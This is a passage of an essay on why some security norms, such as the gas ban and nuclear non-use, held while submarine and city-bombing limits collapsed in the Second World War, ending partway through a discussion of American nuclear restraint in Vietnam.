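# Why some security norms hold under pressure and others collapse, and what this implies for AI

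## What it means for a security norm to hold or to collapse

A security norm is a shared expectation that states should not do a certain thing for their security, whether or not a treaty forbids it. Some of these norms have lasted through wars and crises. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many people fully expected one to, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald recalls in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* (2021). Other norms that looked as firm collapsed quickly. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before bringing passengers and crew to safety, but the rule was breaking down within months of the outbreak of war in 1939. The limits now proposed for artificial intelligence have no track record, so older security norms are among the few sources of evidence on whether such limits would last.

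### Norms, traditions and taboos

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from regularities. Armies move along roads because roads are convenient, and nobody reproaches an army that crosses a field. But a state that breaks a norm attracts disapproval, or at least has to explain itself. The standard need not be a good one. Slavery was also supported by norms, since slaveholders and many other people believed it was proper. Norms also vary in strength, depending on how widely people agree with them.

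A norm is internalised when people take it so much for granted that they obey it almost automatically and no longer debate it. Few people today, for example, discuss whether army medics should have immunity in war. Internalised norms are powerful for this reason, but they are also hard to observe because the people who follow them leave little record of thinking about them.

A taboo is a norm so settled that leaders hardly consider breaking it. If a cabinet weighs an option and rejects it because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, no taboo was at work, even though the outcome is the same. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, adds that people see breaking a taboo as dangerous, with awful or uncertain consequences. She defines the taboo as the belief about the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, so a taboo might explain decades without the use of nuclear weapons, but non-use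 alone does not show that a taboo exists.

A tradition of non-use is weaker than a taboo because it is not absolute. It is sustained by habit, reputation and fear of setting a precedent. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* presents the political scientist T. V. Paul's argument that nuclear restraint comes from the weapons' horrendous effects and the damage those effects would do to a user's reputation. A tradition and a taboo look alike from outside, and only evidence of what leaders thought and said can distinguish them. Even with that evidence, the distinction can be unclear. Tannenwald accepts that a taboo can work through calculation, when leaders fear the political consequences of violating it, and a president who held back for that reason would fit Paul's account about as well as hers.

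### How a norm spreads and settles

The standard account of how norms arise also comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, who describe a "life cycle" of emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade governments to adopt a new standard. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals.

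If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it. In the cascade that follows, governments adopt the norm without much pressure at home, because other states praise those that conform and censure those that do not, and because leaders want legitimacy and esteem. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. In the last stage, professional training and habit lead people to stop questioning the norm.

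Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. For security norms, which states adopt the norm also matters more than how many do. A norm needs the support of what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, those without which it cannot achieve its purpose. For nuclear weapons, these are the few states that have them.

A larger gap is that the life cycle stops at internalisation. Research on norms mostly assumed that change was progressive, as Christopher Kutz complained in *How Norms Die* (2014), and so offered little on how a settled norm might collapse.

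### How to tell whether a norm holds

Whether anyone violates a norm is, on its own, a poor test of whether the norm holds. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, point out that a violation can even strengthen a norm if the violator defends it as a valid exception or other states condemn it, since both responses confirm that the rule exists. They consider a norm stable as long as compliance stays comparatively high and states still call violations what they are, and eroding when violations become widespread and states no longer describe them as violations.

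What violators say is therefore evidence of whether a norm still holds. When the United States explained why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as a sign that the country recognised the emerging norm against them. Denial also suggests recognition, because a government that hides an act expects blame for it. In *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter stresses that openly claiming a norm no longer applies is very different from excusing or denying a violation. Carpenter wondered whether activists who pressed the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terror suspects might defeat their own purpose by prompting it to assert a right it had so far exercised without openly claiming.

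The remaining evidence is how other states react, which is noisy because governments condemn rivals more readily than allies. Researchers combine these signs in different ways, so they can agree on the facts about a norm and still disagree on whether it is dying. Krahmann, in *United States, PMSCs and the State Monopoly on Violence*, asked whether hiring private military companies had changed the norm that only states may use armed force, and used state behaviour and state responses to violations as two of four measures. A review chapter, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), finds that assessments of norm strength vary widely with the concepts behind them and have often led to competing conclusions.

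Restraint can be as misleading as violation when judging whether a norm holds. Tannenwald lists several reasons, other than a taboo, why leaders may not use nuclear weapons: deterrence, fear of escalation, lack of military utility, and lack of readiness. If a weapon is useless, states will comply with a rule against it whether or not the rule has any force. A norm is tested only when a state has both the means and a strong reason to break it. A single army that accepted defeat without using an effective forbidden weapon in its depots would be better evidence that a norm holds than decades in which nobody wanted to use the weapon.

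### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Governments that break a norm usually argue about it, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann hold that what happens to the norm depends on what the argument is about. In an application dispute, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether or how it applies to a case. In a validity dispute, at least one party argues that the norm itself is wrong or no longer binds. Application disputes are routine, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, and they often make the rule more precise. Validity disputes tend to weaken the norm over time.

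Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a norm that survives constant argument is the responsibility to protect. At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that the international community must act if a state massively fails to do so. Governments have argued over particular cases ever since, including Darfur, Libya and Syria. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the norm. Other governments rejected the idea, and the exchange clarified that the norm does not cover natural disasters unless the government is responsible for massive harm to its people. In 2009 a vast majority in the General Assembly declined to renegotiate the text. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude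 that it was premature to declare the norm dead. However, they rely heavily on what governments said. The norm looks much weaker when judged by what governments did for threatened populations, and some of the critics the two scholars cite call it a slogan.

The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, lost support. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, with exemptions for aboriginal hunting and for science, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. At first, states argued about the exemptions. Japan, for instance, went to great lengths to show that its scientific whaling was legal, and in doing so accepted the ban. During the 1990s, the argument shifted to the ban itself. Supporters had justified the moratorium as a temporary measure while scientists were unsure how many whales were left, and some stocks, such as minke whales, turned out not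 to be endangered. Norway, Iceland and Japan, along with several Caribbean and African states, began to assert a right to use natural resources sustainably and to reject the ban as a Western imposition.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame two things for the shift. Aggressive campaigns and threats of American sanctions made whaling a matter of national principle in countries where it had little economic importance, and there was no body to settle disputes about what the rules meant. As of 2013, however, the ban had not collapsed in practice. Norway and Iceland had resumed commercial hunting, but on a small scale. One likely reason is that demand for whale meat had been falling, so few people had much to gain from breaking the ban. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

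Neither example closely resembles most security norms, which require states to refrain from something. One example requires action, and the other governs an industry. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect fewer disputes about how to apply prohibitions, and fewer still when the prohibition is precise.

A decade later, the two scholars and three colleagues tested the argument on more cases in *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023). The book compared four contemporary norms (the ban on torture, the duty to prosecute grave crimes through the International Criminal Court, the responsibility to protect and the whaling moratorium) with two historical cases, privateering (state-licensed raiding of enemy shipping) and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed their core claims, but stayed robust when the dispute was about how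 to apply them, provided that it did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, whether a dispute moved from application to core claims depended on whether states thought the responsible institutions followed fair procedures. In the historical cases, it depended on the challengers' relative power. The historical pattern may be the better guide for weapons norms that no court or commission oversees, because there is little procedure for states to find unfair.

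### Rival accounts of decay

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm starts to decay when some states break it and nobody punishes them. The whaling ban doesn't fit this account well, because support for it fell before violations had risen much. In a later study, Panke and Petersohn gave more weight to circumstances. When challengers are stronger than a norm's defenders and the wider setting is changing, a precise norm collapses because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable setting survives strong challenges.

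Ryder McKeown sees public debate as a danger to norms. In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) argued that after the attacks of September 2001, members of the Bush administration acted as "norm revisionists", recasting torture as a necessary tool against terrorism until much of the American public accepted it. McKeown thought any further torture by liberal states might cause a worldwide crisis for the norm. In a 2009 article McKeown added that a public challenge always weakens a norm somewhat, even when its defenders mostly win. Carpenter objected that an international norm should be judged by how other states react, not by American apathy. By that measure, acceptance of torture did not spread as feared, at least at first. *Contesting the international illegitimacy of torture* reports little evidence that a core group of states supported the administration's position by the end of its term.

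*Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) re-examines four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one requiring a declaration of war. It finds that each had become obsolete, been replaced by another norm or changed its content, rather than died. The paper argues that norms are resilient because they belong to larger structures of rules, and that a norm that seems to be declining in one period can reappear later in modified form.

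This is a useful warning against declaring a norm dead too early, but it depends on a strict definition of death, in which the norm no longer exists in any form. By that definition, a rule meant to protect ships from submarines can survive even while submarines are sinking those ships. For anyone deciding how far to rely on a norm, though, it has collapsed when states with a reason to break it routinely do so and no longer bother to hide or excuse it.

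### Six features for comparing norms

These accounts look mainly at what happens around a norm. Other scholars look for the causes of durability in the norm itself, and they disagree. Finnemore and Sikkink collect claims that clear and specific norms are more effective, which sits awkwardly with Panke and Petersohn's finding that precise ones can be brittle. They also cite Richard Price, a historian of the ban on chemical weapons, who rejects the whole approach on the ground that gas is no more terrible than other weapons that states never singled out in this way. Six features, some belonging to the norm and some to the setting in which states keep or break it, allow a check of such claims against cases:

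- A bright line is a rule whose breach is a yes-or-no matter, such as "none" as against "not too much".
- Visibility is how surely and how soon others learn that someone has broken the norm, and who it was.
- The military value of violation is what a state would gain by breaking the norm, over the best lawful alternative and before counting retaliation or blame.
- A substitute is a permitted means that does most of what the forbidden one would do.
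- The number of hands is how many people or organisations could break the norm on their own decision.
- Fear of retaliation in kind is the expectation that an enemy will answer a breach with the same forbidden act.

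## Poison gas, submarines and city bombing in the Second World War

The Second World War comes closer than any other episode to a controlled comparison of security norms. Before it, the main powers had agreed on, or at least drafted, limits on poison gas, submarine attacks against merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. In the almost six years of war that followed, Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the limits on submarines and bombing. None of them started gas warfare, although all three built up large stocks of gas. The comparison is far from perfect, since the three limits differed in several ways at once.

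### The three rules

The Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of poisonous gases "and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). It did not ban making or storing them. By 1939 Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union were parties, while the United States and Japan had signed but not ratified. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had attached a condition that the Protocol would stop binding them if their enemies, or their enemies' allies, broke it. For these three governments, the ban therefore amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) contrasts such reservations with the later treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which apply whatever other states do.

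The submarine rule had firmer legal standing. The *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments, 1930* (1930), reproduced in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, barred all warships, including submarines, from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless land or another vessel was close enough to make them safe in the prevailing weather. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. When the rest of the 1930 treaty expired, governments restated the rule word for word in the London Protocol of November 1936. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France signed at once, and Germany acceded on 23 November, according to the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*. By July 1938,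 the protocol had eleven signatories and thirty-seven further members, a minister told the UK Parliament (1938).

The limit on bombing was never law. A commission of jurists from six countries drafted air warfare rules at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23, but governments never adopted them in binding form (lagen.nu, *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923*, 1923). The draft, *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (ICRC, 1923), forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, including important arms factories and transport lines in military use. Near the fighting on land, an air force could bomb a town if it could reasonably presume that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Elsewhere, it could not attack an objective if doing so meant bombing civilians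 indiscriminately.

*International Law and Totalitarian War*, a wartime law article, argued that governments had been willing to ban dropping projectiles from the air in 1907 because the weapon seemed unimportant, and that the draft failed because the weapon no longer seemed so after the First World War. The limit on bombing survived as a political commitment. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same.

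### The submarine rule collapses

Germany began the war under orders that followed the rule. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded its submarines, testified at Nuremberg that a German ordinance taken almost literally from the London Protocol guided them, according to the judgment reproduced on the French history site PHDN. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. The submarine's commander had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. The German government denied responsibility and ordered its submarines to leave passenger ships alone.

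The restrictions then fell away in stages. The dates up to May 1940 come from the same judgment on PHDN:

- On 21 September 1939 Germany allowed attacks on any ship, neutral ones included, that sailed without lights at night in the English Channel.
- On 1 October Britain announced that it had ordered its merchant ships to ram submarines where possible.
- On 17 October Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.
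- On 24 November Germany warned neutral countries that their ships were no longer safe around the British Isles and the French coast.
- In January 1940 Germany opened zones in the Bristol Channel and the North Sea where submarines could attack ships of any nationality. On 18 January it added all waters near enemy coasts where it could pretend that mines had done the damage, but exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships.
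- On 8 May 1940 Britain announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.
- On 17 August 1940 Germany declared a total blockade of the British Isles.
- On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

Germany defended most of its early steps as responses to British conduct, with some justification. Britain armed its merchant ships, put many of them in escorted convoys and told them to radio the position of any submarine they saw, which made them part of its naval intelligence. The Nuremberg judges declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They found that sinking neutral ships in declared zones did break the Protocol, since governments had known about such zones from the previous war and had made no exception for them.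 The text on PHDN shows that the judges did not base his sentence on these breaches because of the Skagerrak order and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had fought an unrestricted campaign from its first day in the war.

This sequence fits poorly with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's view that disputes over how a norm applies leave the norm intact. For months Germany argued only about which ships had lost their protection, but each time it excluded more ships, until the rule protected almost none. The pretence about mines shows that Germany still expected blame, and the exemption for powerful neutrals shows that it feared their blame in particular.

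Sinking merchant ships without warning or rescue had very high military value. A single gun on a merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine, so stopping to warn and rescue meant giving up the surprise the submarine depended on. Germany had no good substitute because its surface fleet was too small to blockade Britain. It also had little to fear from retaliation in kind, because the British blockade had already driven most German merchant shipping off the oceans. In the Pacific, American submarines later sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

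### The bombing limit collapses

At first both sides in western Europe were careful about bombing cities. During the winter of 1939–40 British bombers attacked German warships and dropped leaflets over German cities. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily in September 1939, but it was besieging the city and could claim that the attack supported its ground forces.

On 14 May 1940, during the invasion of the Netherlands, German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while its surrender was under negotiation. The attack killed about 850 people, though early reports put the figure at many thousands. The next day the British War Cabinet authorised raids on oil and railway targets in Germany east of the Rhine. These were military objectives under the Hague draft, but the bombers flew at night and could rarely find them.

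On the night of 24 August 1940 German bombers hit central London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and on 7 September Germany began its sustained attack on London. In December, after a German raid had wrecked Coventry, Britain aimed at the centre of a German town for the first time, in a raid on Mannheim. In August 1941 an official British study of aerial photographs found that only one in three of the crews who believed they had hit their target had come within five miles of it. Rather than stop the raids, the Air Ministry told Bomber Command on 14 February 1942 to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

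The United States held out longest against bombing cities indiscriminately. In Europe its air force aimed at factories and railways by day, though it often bombed through cloud with little idea of what it was hitting. Over Japan it stopped distinguishing between such targets and the cities around them. On the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo and killed some 100,000 people, and they later burned more than sixty other cities. By August the limit on bombing cities was so weak that the atomic attacks seemed to fit existing practice. Price and Tannenwald note in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that the heaviest conventional bombing of the war came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

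No government announced that killing civilians from the air was acceptable. Each step towards bombing cities looked like a mistake, a reprisal or a slightly looser reading of "military objective". Deliberate attacks on civilians were also hard to identify, because people on the ground could see that bombs had hit houses but not whether the crews had aimed at them.

### The gas ban holds, with exceptions

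Governments had expected gas attacks, and Britain had issued some 38 million gas masks to civilians by the outbreak of war. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe the Protocol, and the ban on battlefield gas held between the main European powers until the war ended in 1945. Soviet accounts describe one exception, in which German troops pumped toxic smoke into quarries near Kerch in 1942 to overcome soldiers and civilians sheltering there.

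Elsewhere, states used gas against opponents that could not reply in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937, including mustard gas at Yichang in 1941. The ban also had no bearing on the German government's murder of millions of people, most of them Jews, many of whom it killed with gas in extermination camps. Horror at gas therefore does not explain why that government held back from using it on the battlefield.

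Several governments considered using gas in battle:

- In June 1940 the head of the British army, John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England. Some officers objected on principle, but Britain prepared aircraft for the task.
- In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on German cities. He dismissed the moral objection. Bombing open cities had been forbidden in the last war, he wrote, and now everybody did it, so the matter was "simply a question of fashion". The chiefs advised against gas, partly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".
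- In May 1945 the US Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, suggested using gas against Japanese troops who were holding out in fortified positions. Japan surrendered before the United States had settled the matter.
- Germany had some 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not possess. In 1943 an industrial chemist, Otto Ambros, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make such agents too, which was wrong. Some Nazi leaders urged Hitler to use it near the end of the war, but he never ordered it.

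The restraint also survived a serious accident. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed more than eighty Allied servicemen, but neither side treated the disaster as the start of gas warfare.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that the form of the gas limit helped it survive. His *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, treats restraint in war as a bargain between enemies who can hardly talk to each other. Each side has to show through its actions which limit it proposes and guess which limit the other will accept, so there is little room for detailed conditions.

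A rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The belligerents could have allowed gas only against soldiers, for instance, or only for a defending army. Schelling grants that some such limits might have made sense without favouring either side. But an enemy was unlikely to choose the same one, and a failed first attempt could have ruined the chance of any limit. "No gas" was the one rule that both sides could settle on without negotiating. On this view, the Geneva Protocol supplied an agreement that each side could keep for as long as the other did, but it did not itself cause the restraint.

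At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, as Price and Tannenwald recount, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban instead. If the conference had followed the experts' advice, states would have entered the war with much the same kind of rule for gas as for bombing.

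The submarine rule collapsed even though it was precise. The Nuremberg judges called it explicit in requiring a commander who could not rescue the people on board to let the ship go. Its precision did not make it a bright line in Schelling's sense, because the Protocol allowed submarines to sink merchant ships under certain conditions, so a sinking was not in itself a breach. To identify a breach, an observer had to know whether the ship had been armed, had resisted or had refused to stop, and often the only witnesses were the submarine's crew and survivors in lifeboats. The equivalent of "no gas" would have been "no submarine attacks on merchant ships", which nobody had agreed to.

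Schelling's argument therefore explains Germany's gradual slide quite well, but it explains the American decision of December 1941 much less well. With a single order, the United States discarded a rule it had signed, because unrestricted submarine attacks offered a large advantage against an island empire that depended on imports. A bright line might have slowed Germany in 1939, but it is hard to believe that one would have held back the US Navy.

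The scope of "no gas" is also disputed. The United States maintains that the Geneva Protocol does not cover riot-control agents such as tear gas, which it used widely in Vietnam. The dispute has remained limited to these marginal cases.

### Norm strength against military culture

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro used the three cases to ask whether stronger norms produce more restraint. He judged each norm's prewar strength by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what is forbidden and how well governments understand it. Durability is how long the rule has existed and how well it has held up against earlier challenges and violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept the rule in their statements and treaties, and whether they attach conditions.

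Legro ranked the submarine rule as the most robust across the three measures combined, followed by the gas ban and then the bombing limit. The legal record makes that order plausible. The submarine rule was detailed and bound every major belligerent. The gas ban was clear, but some states had attached reservations, the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and it had just failed in Ethiopia. The bombing limit rested on an unadopted draft with many terms that each air force could interpret for itself.

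Strength alone did not decide which of these norms held. The submarine rule was the strongest but collapsed first, while the weaker ban on gas held. Only the limit on bombing, the weakest of the three, fared as its strength would suggest.

Legro concludes that the organisational culture of the armed forces predicted better. By this he means the beliefs within a military service about how to fight a war. A service that has built its plans around a forbidden method will prepare for it, notice every enemy breach and press political leaders for permission. A service that dislikes the method will neglect it, and leaders will find it unready when they ask. This can explain why countries facing the same rule behaved differently:

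- The German submarine force saw itself as a weapon against trade. An American naval account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, describes Dönitz's faith that war would inevitably bring unrestricted attacks on merchant ships. The British navy valued battleships and saw submarines mainly as a threat or as support for the fleet, and it kept to the rule for longer.
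- The British air force had justified its existence as a separate service by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland. The German air force had trained mostly to support armies, and in 1940 Britain was the readier of the two to attack targets deep in the other's territory.
- No major army had built its plans around gas. Commanders tended to see it as a nuisance that slowed their own troops.

The theory is persuasive on Britain and Germany, but less so on the United States. American submarine crews trained before the war mainly to scout for the battle fleet and attack warships, yet the navy ordered unrestricted attacks on its first day at war. Culture may also partly reflect a country's situation. Germany had a weak surface fleet and an enemy that depended on imports, so it had good reason to develop a submarine force that favoured attacking merchant ships, whatever its officers' traditions.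 Three kinds of warfare in a single war are also too few to separate the effect of culture from the military value of breaking a norm, since services tend to plan around methods they expect to work.

### Why the gas ban held

According to Price and Tannenwald, histories of the war usually give three reasons for the absence of gas warfare: fear of retaliation, unprepared armies, and a general abhorrence reinforced by public opinion and law. Others add that gas was not worth using.

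Fear of retaliation is the explanation for restraint in using gas that has the best direct evidence. Churchill publicly warned Germany in May 1942 that Britain would answer gas with gas, Roosevelt gave a similar warning in 1943, and the British chiefs of staff cited retaliation as a reason not to use gas in 1944. Italy and Japan used gas on people who could not respond in kind. Hitler believed the Allies might also have nerve agents, which suggests that fear of retaliation could restrain a government even when the fear was partly mistaken.

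Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the warring powers held back from using gas. Price and Tannenwald ask why it should have deterred gas when it failed to deter incendiary raids or attacks on civilian shipping. Britain and Germany both expected terrible losses from bombing, but they bombed each other anyway. Price and Tannenwald also point out that the United States did not use gas on Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where they think it would have been enormously effective and Japan could not seriously threaten to retaliate. The Pacific case is weaker than it looks, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas there might have set off gas warfare in Europe. The United States was free of that worry for only about the last three months of the war.

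Poor preparation helps explain the restraint of the early years, when stocks were small and Britain would have struggled to sustain a gas campaign, but it cannot explain the restraint of 1944, when both sides had plenty of gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared partly because moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, the norm may have worked by shaping military culture, which would make Legro's contest between the two less clear-cut than it appears. Legro's measures would not capture this effect, because they rate the norm by treaties and diplomacy rather than by its influence inside armies.

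Gas probably had little military value against a protected enemy. Troops with masks could survive it, contaminated ground hindered an attacker, and the German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. Price and Tannenwald reply that experts never settled the question, and that armed forces judged gas useful on many occasions. Both points can be true, because gas was much more useful against Ethiopians or Chinese without masks. Governments roughly followed this pattern, using gas against unprotected enemies but not against well-equipped armies.

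Richard Price attributes restraint in the use of gas to a stigma that he thinks owed much to accident. Delegates to the Hague conference of 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed them, largely because they thought the ban would not matter. After the First World War the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, and the resulting alarm strengthened the case for prohibition. The Washington treaty never took effect, because France objected to its submarine clauses, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Each new ban seemed to restate an old one, which made it easier to accept. By 1939 governments regarded using gas as crossing a threshold, but they had never regarded using incendiary bombs that way.

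The best evidence for the stigma is a change in how governments defended their use of gas. In the First World War Germany argued that gas was no crueller than artillery, and an American senator still claimed in the 1920s that it was the more humane weapon. Both arguments disputed the validity of the norm itself. Italy did not argue this when it used gas in Ethiopia, and neither did Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of that war, then pleaded self-defence while endorsing the general rule.

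The stigma against gas had limits that suited powerful states. Italy excused its use of gas in Ethiopia by claiming that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation, and Price and Tannenwald think the ban was always weaker outside wars between industrial states. Fear of retaliation would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the pattern whether stigma or fear held states back. Churchill's complaint about parsons and warriors suggests that both did in 1944, though the advice he received came from the military.

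Restraint during the war probably strengthened the stigma against gas. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price said that people never got used to images of civilians choking on gas as they did to images of civilians killed by bombs. This helps explain why the norms against gas and city bombing diverged further after 1945, but not why they first diverged. When gas killed many people in Syria in 2013, both sides denied using it, and Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the denials and the outcry were reinforcing the norm. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn. International investigators later found that its government had continued to use chlorine and, in April 2017, the nerve agent sarin, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind.

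## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons offer a better test than gas of how far stigma, rather than fear of retaliation, restrains states. The main enemies in the Second World War could all have answered a gas attack in kind, so that case cannot fully separate the two. In Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, the United States fought opponents without nuclear weapons, and each time people in or near the government considered using them. Minutes, memoranda and memoirs record many of the reasons why presidents did not.

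### Four explanations

Scholars offer four main explanations for non-use, and each implies something different about what those documents should contain.

- If deterrence explains it, leaders hold back because they fear nuclear retaliation. They should be much readier to use nuclear weapons when neither the enemy nor its allies are likely to reply with their own.
- If the weapons lacked suitable targets, leaders should talk mainly about what they could hit, how many bombs they had and whether conventional ones would do. They should use a nuclear weapon when it alone can do an important job.
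- If a tradition of non-use explains it, leaders should consider the option and reject it because of the damage to their reputation and the precedent. A large enough emergency could outweigh both. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, attribute this view to Paul and to the political scientist Scott Sagan.
- If a taboo explains it, leaders should hardly discuss the option, or should dismiss it as simply wrong.

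In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) looked for signs of a taboo in American decisions and chose wars in which fear of nuclear retaliation could not easily explain restraint.

### Korea, 1950–53

China's entry into the Korean War in November 1950 threatened American and allied forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon the year before but had little ability to attack the United States. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the allied forces, called for nuclear strikes. Officers who agreed with him expected to destroy large groups of troops in Korea and air bases in Manchuria.

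The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised against using nuclear weapons in Korea. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. They also mentioned world opinion and the risk of escalation. When President Harry Truman let slip at a press conference that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. A State Department official warned that the world would react very differently to a nuclear attack than to a conventional one, even if the military results were identical.

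It is hard to settle whether Korea offered suitable targets for the bomb, because officers who wanted to use it generally saw targets and those who opposed using it did not. In March 1951, a research group told MacArthur that there were many large targets but that American forces were badly prepared to attack them. Tannenwald attributes this poor preparation partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

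One target did seem to require a nuclear weapon. Truman's advisers considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, dropped the largest American conventional bomb on it, but the bomb barely marked the surface. Vandenberg reported that only a nuclear weapon would work, and Truman refused. This account comes from later recollections by Dean Rusk, then a State Department official. Truman may also have been wary of attacking a target on the Chinese border. American aircraft did not bomb the Yalu power plants, even with conventional weapons, until June 1952. Truman did not rule out nuclear weapons entirely, since in April 1951 MacArthur's successor received authority for a nuclear strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

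Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to use nuclear weapons to end the stalemate in Korea cheaply. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 and now included smaller weapons for the battlefield. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on nuclear weapons. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

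In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China if peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then attack them in the open with nuclear weapons, which would have broken the norms against both chemical and nuclear weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, long before the plan was due to take effect. Tannenwald argues that the emerging taboo gained time by preventing casual use of the bomb. That may be right, but Eisenhower saw the taboo as something other people believed in and was prepared to defy it.

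### Vietnam

By the 1960s the United States had plenty of small nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald 2003), the Joint Chiefs argued in March 1964 that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese invasion of Southeast Asia. When President Lyndon Johnson consulted Eisenhower in February 1965, Eisenhower advised using nuclear weapons if China intervened.

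Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in the refusal. Officials worried more about a large conventional war with China that might get out of control. George Ball, a senior State Department official, gave the fullest argument against nuclear use in an October 1964 memo, with more than a dozen paragraphs on the political damage. He wrote that using even one nuclear weapon would free the Soviet Union from the inhibitions that world opinion had placed on it.

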